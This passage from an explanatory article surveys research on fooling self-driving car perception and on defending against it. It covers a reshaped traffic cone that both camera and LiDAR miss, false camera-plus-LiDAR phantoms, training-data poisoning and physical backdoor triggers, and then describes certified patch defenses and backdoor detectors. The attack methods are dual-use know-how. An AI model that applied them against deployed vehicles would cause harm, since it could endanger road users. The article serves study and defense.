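The simulation also reveals a limit to the idea that an appearing attack needs only one success. SIB did mislead the simulated car's detector, but only at close range, too late to make the car stop. In a separate outdoor comparison with YOLOv3, SIB worked up to about 15 meters away, while DiffSign worked up to 30. To affect the driving, a false sign has to register while the car still has time to react. (The projected stereo pattern that triggered emergency braking in a driving test is stronger evidence of an effect on driving, but that attack corrupts distance estimates.)

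### What a second sensor adds

Traffic sign recognition seems to depend on cameras alone. For 12 of 13 car brands, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on manufacturers' websites that sign recognition combines the camera with any other source. To detect obstacles, many self-driving systems fuse data from different sensors, usually a camera and a LiDAR. The camera supplies color and texture, and the LiDAR supplies distance and shape. Stickers barely change a LiDAR's measurements, so the LiDAR should still detect an object that the stickers hide from the camera.

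If an attack deceives each sensor 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, it deceives both only 1 percent of the time. More generally,

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{camera}) \times P(\text{LiDAR, given that the camera fails})$$

The protection comes from the second factor being small. An attacker who can make both sensors fail for the same reason pushes that factor toward 1.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the software combines the sensors' results. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their outputs. With two sensors, if the software accepts an object only when both detectors report it, an attacker must fool both to create a false object but only one to hide a real one. If the software accepts an object when either detector reports it, the reverse is true.

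| Fusion rule | A hiding attack must deceive | An appearing attack must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Report what either sensor detects | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Report only what both sensors detect | One sensor | Both sensors |

With three sensors and a majority vote, either attack has to fool two of them. In early fusion, the software combines the data before detecting objects, and a network learns how much weight to give each source. This can be more accurate, but nothing guarantees that correct data from one sensor will outweigh false data from another. In the ATLAS simulations, for example, a detector that also used camera images still accepted some of the false LiDAR cars.

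Few studies have looked at attacks on sensor fusion itself. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of 48 studies, found that most examined a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited.

### One object that both sensors miss

An attacker can hide an object from both camera and LiDAR by changing its shape, which alters the camera's image and the LiDAR's points at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a traffic cone designed this way, which looks slightly worn but which neither sensor's detector reports. The attacker leaves the cone, perhaps filled with something heavy, in the road for a car to hit.

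The search starts from a computer model of an ordinary cone and moves the corners of its surface by up to 2 centimeters in each direction. A simulated camera and a simulated LiDAR show how each change affects the two detectors. The LiDAR detectors group points into cells and use summaries such as the average height in each cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so the gradient is usually zero. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation with usable gradients. With this change, the cone succeeded in all 100 test scenes, compared with 8 percent for random dents of similar average size and 9 percent for a genetic algorithm without gradients.

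The attack was white-box and targeted detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. An attempt counted as successful only if both the camera's detector and the LiDAR's detector missed the object, so a successful attempt would defeat either rule in the table above. Only two of the four kinds of test used real sensors.

| Test | Software or hardware | Sensors | Result with the altered object |
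|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added to recorded road scenes | Software | Both | Missed in 91–100% of scenes |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Software | Both | Collision in all 100 runs |
| Full-size cube on a road | Hardware | LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Cone on a model road, about one-seventh scale | Hardware | Both | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |

Control tests with normal objects support the attack's results. The simulated car never hit a normal cone, the LiDAR detector found a normal cube in 84 of 99 frames, and the system detected a normal miniature cone at 19 of 20 positions. The altered miniature cone also evaded a combination with a different LiDAR detector at 17 of 20 positions, although that combination missed the normal cone at four positions.

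No test put one full-size object in front of both a real camera and a real LiDAR. The cube was a different shape from the cone and was aimed at an older LiDAR detector. The team had lost access to the vehicle by the time it tested both sensors, so it used a phone camera and a smaller LiDAR in the laboratory. The miniature cone's distance from the sensors was equivalent to 3 to 3.5 meters at full scale. Cao and colleagues give 7 meters as the braking distance at 25 mph, so a car at that speed could not stop in time if it first detected the cone 3.5 meters away. The evidence for greater distances, from 5 to 35 meters, comes from software, where the cone succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

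A separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound might still prevent the crash. Cao and colleagues reply that such systems are imperfect, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60 percent of the time. A car that stops suddenly may also be hit from behind.

### False signals that agree

An appearing attack needs the camera and the LiDAR to detect the same false object in the same place. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes using an infrared projector to create a false image for the camera and a signal injector to create matching LiDAR points.

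The attack targets an early-fusion system, which uses the known positions of the two sensors to project each LiDAR point onto the camera's picture. The system attaches the visual features at that pixel to the point and passes the result to a detector. If the false points land on the false image, they receive the visual features of a car or a pedestrian, and the data from the two sensors seem to agree.

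The attacker also has to get the timing right. The LiDAR in the test data completes ten scans a second, and the system matches scans to pictures within tens of milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 meters during one scan, so the attacker would have to keep correcting both signals to hold the phantom in place.

Khan and Hasan edited 400 recorded scenes instead of building either device. They added a patch to the picture and a cluster of points to the LiDAR data, and counted an attack as successful when the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded for 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall. The average confidence was 0.75 for cars, but for pedestrians it was 0.56, not far above the threshold.

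This result does not show that agreement between the sensors caused the deception, because Khan and Hasan report no test with the false LiDAR points alone. Their detector was based on PointPillars, which *SoK*, a paper they wrote with a colleague, lists among methods that use only laser data, so the false points may have been enough without the camera patch. Testing each scene with both false signals, with only the points, with only the patch, and with neither would show what the patch contributed.

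### Use outside research

In all these experiments, researchers tested attacks they had made or rebuilt themselves. The results show what an attacker could do to some systems, but not how often anyone has tried it with malicious intent.

Crash statistics do not fill this gap. According to *SoK*, the US road safety agency received reports of 617 crashes involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total does not count attacks. The survey cites it to show that accidents have increased as these vehicles have spread.

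Documented cases of physical deception outside research, such as the masks and wigs that Vassilev and colleagues describe, involve identity checks rather than cars. The disguises were ordinary, and nothing suggests that anyone optimized them against a model.

An attack on a car could also be hard to recognize afterward. Investigators might mistake a sticker for graffiti or an altered traffic cone for a damaged one, and a projected pattern would be gone by the time they arrived. To tell an attack from an ordinary perception error, they would need the car's raw sensor recordings as well as its list of detected objects.

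## Defenses at deployment and during training

A car's memory for signs or its second sensor can stop an attack by accident, but a deliberate defense has to suit the stage at which the attack happens. False labels in the training data remain if developers only check new pictures, and a review of that data can't detect a sticker that someone puts on a sign a year later. Backdoors involve both training and deployment, so developers can look for them in the training data, in the finished model or in the pictures it receives.

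### Adversarial training

Adversarial training takes place before a model's release, but its purpose is to resist evasion. At each step, the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\, \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \,\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search for the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$. The minimum outside them is ordinary training on the pictures this search produces.

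The model is trained only on the changes in the set $S$. If these are small changes to pixel values, the training may not help against a black sticker. A developer can also add simulated stickers, shadows or false LiDAR points to $S$. The training can then cover changes to objects, light and sensors, but only in the forms the developer simulated.

The redness classifier, which labels a sign "stop" if its redness is above 50, shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose stop signs have a redness of 80 and speed limit signs 20. If an attacker can change either by up to 25, stop signs stay at 55 or above and speed limit signs at 45 or below, so the classifier still labels both correctly. If the attacker can change them by up to 35, a stop sign can fall to 45 and a speed limit sign can rise to 55, so no threshold can reliably separate them. The model then has to rely on other features, such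 as the sign's shape. If those are less informative, it will misread more unaltered signs.

Vassilev and colleagues' report for NIST (2025) lists adversarial training among three classes of defense that have proved resilient, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation. If each attack used in training takes ten gradient steps, a training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one, though the finished model runs as fast as one trained normally.

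Adversarial training also relies on the training labels being correct. If a poisoned picture of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", the training teaches the model to give that wrong answer for adversarially altered versions of the picture too.

Randomized smoothing, another of the three classes, provides a provable guarantee. The system runs the model on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee covers any perturbation whose total size, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, stays below a limit. If the limit is 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers equal changes of up to 0.66 on the usual 0 to 255 scale when an attacker alters all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color picture, or up to 7.4 when the attacker alters only a 20 by 20 pixel patch. A dark shadow or a black sticker requires larger changes,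 so the guarantee does not cover it.

### Guarantees against patches

A useful guarantee against stickers has to hold for any change confined to a small area of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieves this by covering parts of the image, and it works with any image classifier.

The masks must overlap enough that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighboring masks start $s$ pixels apart, a mask needs a width of

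$$m = p + s - 1$$

For example, a square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. If square masks 64 pixels wide start at most 33 pixels apart, a six by six grid of them is enough to ensure that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

PatchCleanser runs the classifier on 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it tests each answer that differs from the majority by keeping the mask that produced it and adding each of the masks in turn as a second one. If the answer never changes, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

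The guarantee depends on how the classifier $f$ treats the clean picture $x$ with the correct label $y$:

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_i,\, m_j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means covering part of the picture with a mask. If this condition holds, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. At least one of the 36 answers is correct, because one of the masks covers the whole patch. That answer stays correct under every second mask, so it wins even if it starts in the minority. A wrong minority answer is rejected, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

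Researchers call the share of test pictures that meet this condition certified robust accuracy. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this is a lower bound on accuracy under a patch attack. The table compares two settings of PatchCleanser with the best earlier defense, for a patch covering 2 percent of a picture from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h while the defense processes one picture.

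| Defense | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Time per picture | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms | 9.3 m |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms | 1.1 m |
| Best earlier defense (PatchGuard) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms | 0.6 m |

The same classifier without a defense was 84.8 percent accurate, so the defense's main drawback is the time it takes. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel or checking only some video frames.

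The defender also has to estimate the largest patch an attacker might use, because the guarantee doesn't hold for a bigger one. Unusual shapes and separate stickers make certification harder. On 500 test pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent for a square patch covering 1 percent of the picture, but 49.8 percent when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2 percent for one patch covering 2 percent and 45.8 percent for two patches covering 1 percent each. Separate patches matter for road signs because Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers on their stop sign.

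#### The symbol in the middle of the sign

A picture of a dog usually still looks like a dog with a square missing, but a speed limit sign without its number could show any limit. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the effect of masking on 2,000 pictures of German signs. A small network was wrong about 3 percent of the time with a single mask at the edge of the picture, and 50 to 59 percent of the time with one over the center. None of the 651 speed limit signs met the condition for a guarantee.

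The team then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defense's masks, with extra training on masks near the center. The table gives the results for patches covering 2.4 percent of the picture.

| Network and training | Clean pictures, no defense | Clean pictures, with defense | Certified | Attacked pictures, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
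| Small network, with masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defense slightly lowered accuracy on attacked pictures, because the masks caused errors too. Training with masks greatly increased the number of guarantees, but Saxena and colleagues do not report how many were for speed limit signs. ResNet-50 received guarantees for 60 percent of the pictures, or 1,200, and 1,349 of the pictures show other kinds of sign, so it is possible that no speed limit sign received a guarantee. Certifying a picture also takes 666 runs of the network, one for each mask and each pair of masks.

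#### Newer masking defenses

Tests of PatchCleanser can measure how many pictures have a guarantee, but a car must determine whether to trust the sign in front of it, which may already have a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defenses cannot certify a picture with a successful patch. These defenses require the answers with masks to match the answer without one, and the mask that covers the patch always changes the answer.

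MRCert instead uses different tests for clean pictures and for pictures that seem to contain one patch. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it scored 35.1 percent on a measure of how often a defense can still certify a picture after an attack. The earlier method PatchCURE failed completely on this measure. MRCert could be slow because its tests involve up to four masks at a time. A set of 36 masks has 666 combinations of one or two masks, but 66,711 combinations of up to four.

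Other defenses guarantee only an alarm, which is easier to guarantee than a correct label. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, one such defense certified up to 74.3 percent of pictures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer one, HiCert, which extends the guarantee to pictures that the model misclassifies or labels inconsistently under different masks. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, and a driverless car still needs a way to respond to it.

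These methods protect classifiers. For detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which certifies objects against patches meant to hide them and lowers performance on clean pictures by about 1 percent.

#### Light over the whole picture

All these guarantees assume that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. In the example with 36 masks, each mask covers about 8 percent of the picture, so if colored light changes every pixel, any pair of masks leaves at least 84 percent of the picture altered. No masked copy is then free of the attacker's changes, and the first step of the proof fails. The classifier may still give the correct answer, but correctness is no longer guaranteed.

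Guarantees against patch attacks cover small stickers and could cover a small spot of light that leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. They do not cover a pattern on a whole car, a wide shadow, a smudge on the lens or stripes from a flickering lamp.

Even a small sticker may fall outside the guarantee on a real camera. If a bright red sticker makes the camera adjust its color balance or exposure, the pixels around the sticker also change. Neither study could reveal this problem, because Saxena and colleagues added their patches to image files, and Xiang and colleagues checked the condition for a guarantee on pictures without patches.

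### Comparing frames and sensors

A system can also check its own measurements for contradictions. A car that appears 15 meters ahead without having approached is suspicious. A LiDAR scan with many points from the road directly behind a car is also suspicious, because a real car would have blocked the laser.

Requiring five more scans before accepting a detection would take half a second with a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in that time. This rule would reject a brief false signal, but not the attacks in the ATLAS benchmark, which last about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose that duration partly because existing spoofing equipment can sustain it. Requiring higher confidence would not be enough either, because for most detectors and settings, at least 20 percent of the false cars reported had a confidence above 0.7.

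Checks over time work best against attacks whose signals start or stop suddenly, including many sensor attacks and some attacks with lamps. These checks are weak against stickers, which look much the same in every frame.

Comparing sensors can help against all three kinds of attack, since many attacks deceive only one kind of sensor. The comparison fails if an attack deceives both sensors in the same way, as Cao and colleagues' reshaped traffic cone did. NIST reports that models combining several kinds of data may resist some attacks but can be vulnerable to attacks on every kind of data at once.

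If two sensors disagree, the system still has to choose which reading to use, so an attacker who causes a wrong reading in only one of them may still hide a real object or make a nonexistent one appear. Extra sensors and the computation to compare their readings also add to the cost.

### Protecting the sensor

Some sensor attacks are easiest to stop before the measurement reaches a model. An infrared filter stops attacks with infrared lamps, though it somewhat weakens night vision. It has no effect on attacks that use visible light or stickers. A filter also cannot stop LiDAR spoofing, because the attacker uses the same wavelength as the sensor.

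A LiDAR can make spoofing harder by sending its pulses at slightly random times. To create a false car closer to the LiDAR than they are, attackers have to send their pulse before the LiDAR's pulse reaches them, so they must predict its timing. If the LiDAR randomly varies the timing of each pulse within a 200-nanosecond window, the false car's points scatter over 30 meters. Attackers can still respond to pulses as they arrive, but the resulting false points can only appear at the attackers' distance or beyond.

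Random timing does much less against point removal. In the removal attack that ATLAS simulates, a receiver detects the LiDAR's pulse and triggers a rapid series of false ones, so the attacker doesn't need to predict when each pulse will come. For a camera that reads its chip row by row, random exposure times would make it harder for an attacker to choose where stripes appear, but would not remove them. These measures protect only against attacks on the sensor, since a correctly working camera still records a sticker on a sign.

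### When the attacker knows the defense

A defense may look effective because it was tested against an attack designed for an undefended model. In adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack to defeat it.

Defensive distillation, a method that changes how a network is trained, made one attack much less successful without removing the network's weaknesses. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it reduced the attack's success rate on one network from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. It also made the gradients that the attack relied on smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$, so the attacker had almost no information about how to change the input. NIST reports that a later attack by Carlini and Wagner was effective against defensive distillation.

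Attackers can also work around a gradient that is exactly zero. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when running the model but ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it may be good enough to find an input that the model gets wrong.

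NIST warns about weak tests because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defenses. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defenses with attacks designed for each one.

Saxena and colleagues designed their patches to target the networks without the defense, which weakens their result for attacked pictures. An adaptive attacker could probably push ResNet-50's accuracy below 85.7 percent, but not below the certified 60.0 percent if the patch stays within the assumed size. Defenses without a proof don't guarantee a minimum accuracy. A convincing test of a physical defense would also let the attacker improve the pattern in front of the real camera while the defense is running.

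### Controlling and filtering the training data

A developer can start defending against poisoning by recording where each picture came from and who labeled it. They can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the picture's file, and recompute it later to check whether anyone has edited the file. NIST lists such checks of origin and integrity among its measures against poisoning, along with limits on who can access the data.

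A hash would show that someone had edited a photograph after the developer received it. It would not detect a false label from an authorized annotator or a patterned sign placed in front of the camera, since the photograph of the sign is genuine. If the developer later discovers one false label, they can use records of each item's origin to review everything else from the same person or place.

Checking a random sample of the labels catches only some attacks. Han and colleagues needed 20 poisoned pictures among 3,626 to shift lane boundaries. An inspector who examined 100 of those pictures at random would have about a 43 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned one, and would need to examine about 500 for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the inspector recognizes every poisoned picture, which is unlikely when the labels are correct.

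Developers can also filter the data automatically. One early method rejects a sample if adding it to the training set makes the model less accurate. This can expose poison meant to ruin the whole model, but it can miss a backdoor, which barely changes accuracy on clean pictures. Testing every sample this way also takes a lot of computation. Other methods look for samples that differ from the rest. According to NIST, these methods work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, so an attacker who poisons fewer samples is less likely to be discovered, though the attack is also less likely to succeed.

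### Detecting backdoors with physical triggers

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures are two filters of this kind. Both compare how the trained network's units respond to each training picture. Activation Clustering groups the responses and looks for a separate group of poisoned pictures, while Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers.

Neural Cleanse examines the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label $y_k$, it searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to every picture. In simplified form, it solves

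$$\min_{M,\,t} \; \sum_i L\big(\theta,\; (1-M) \cdot x_i + M \cdot t,\; y_k\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert$$

Here $M$ determines which pixels change, $t$ is the pattern that replaces them, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing many pixels. If most labels require changing about 1,000 pixels but one requires changing only 50, that label probably has a backdoor.

STRIP works at deployment by blending each new picture with several random clean ones and running the model on the blends. An ordinary picture should get different labels in different blends, but a picture with a strong trigger should get the same label every time.

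In 2020, Wenger and colleagues tested all four defenses on face recognition models backdoored with physical triggers. For Neural Cleanse, the table gives the share of backdoored models it identified, out of ten for each trigger. For the other three, which look for pictures containing the trigger, it gives the average share of those pictures they identified.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
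|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation Clustering was worse than these numbers suggest, because it also flagged 58 to 74 percent of clean pictures, a higher rate than for poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues found that many of the same units responded to faces with and without the accessories, probably because the network already recognized features of these real objects, whereas an artificial block of pixels stands out more.

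Removing the pictures that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack's success by less than 2 percent. The remaining poisoned pictures can explain this. A training set with 428 clean pictures and 143 poisoned ones would still have about 80 poisoned ones after filtering, or about 16 percent of the total, and the team had found that 15 to 25 percent was enough for an effective backdoor.

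STRIP failed because the accessories became hard to see in the blended pictures. Trigger size cannot fully explain why Neural Cleanse failed. It looks for unusually small changes, so it might be expected to miss large objects such as a bandana, but it also missed every model with a tattoo as the trigger.

A quarter of the training data was poisoned, which should have favored the filters. The tests used only ten people and older networks, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But the basic problem remained in 2025, when NIST wrote that most defenses against backdoors assumed a fixed trigger pattern and an older type of image classifier. It expected more natural triggers to be difficult for methods that reconstruct the trigger or inspect the model. One inspection method can be used without knowing the trigger, but it requires training thousands of other models for comparison.

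#### Limiting what a few pictures can do

Some defenses limit the effect of poisoned samples without trying to find them. Deep Partition Aggregation, which NIST includes among the certified defenses, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a vote. Each poisoned sample can affect only one model. If 35 of 50 models label a picture "stop" and the other 15 label it "speed limit", nine poisoned samples can change at most nine votes, so "stop" still wins by at least 26 to 24. The defense requires training all 50 models, which are usually less accurate because each is trained on only a fiftieth of the data.

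If a developer divides road pictures into 50 parts without regard to location, 50 frames of the same altered sign could end up in all 50 parts and affect every model. Keeping all pictures from one place in the same part would limit an attacker who altered a single sign, but a dishonest annotator could still add false labels to pictures from many places.

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to defend against evasion, but it can also help against some backdoors because its proof does not depend on how the classifier got its parameters. If a poisoned classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly under every pair of masks, a sticky note that fits under one mask cannot change the final answer. The guarantee would not cover sunglasses or a bandana larger than the assumed patch size.

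### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also treats attacks during training and at deployment separately. For AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, it requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and against adversarial examples. It does not prescribe a particular defense or a maximum attack success rate.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act itself lists, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

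Article 15 does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles, because Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. A carmaker's duty to defend against stickers or poisoned training data would therefore have to come from those rules.
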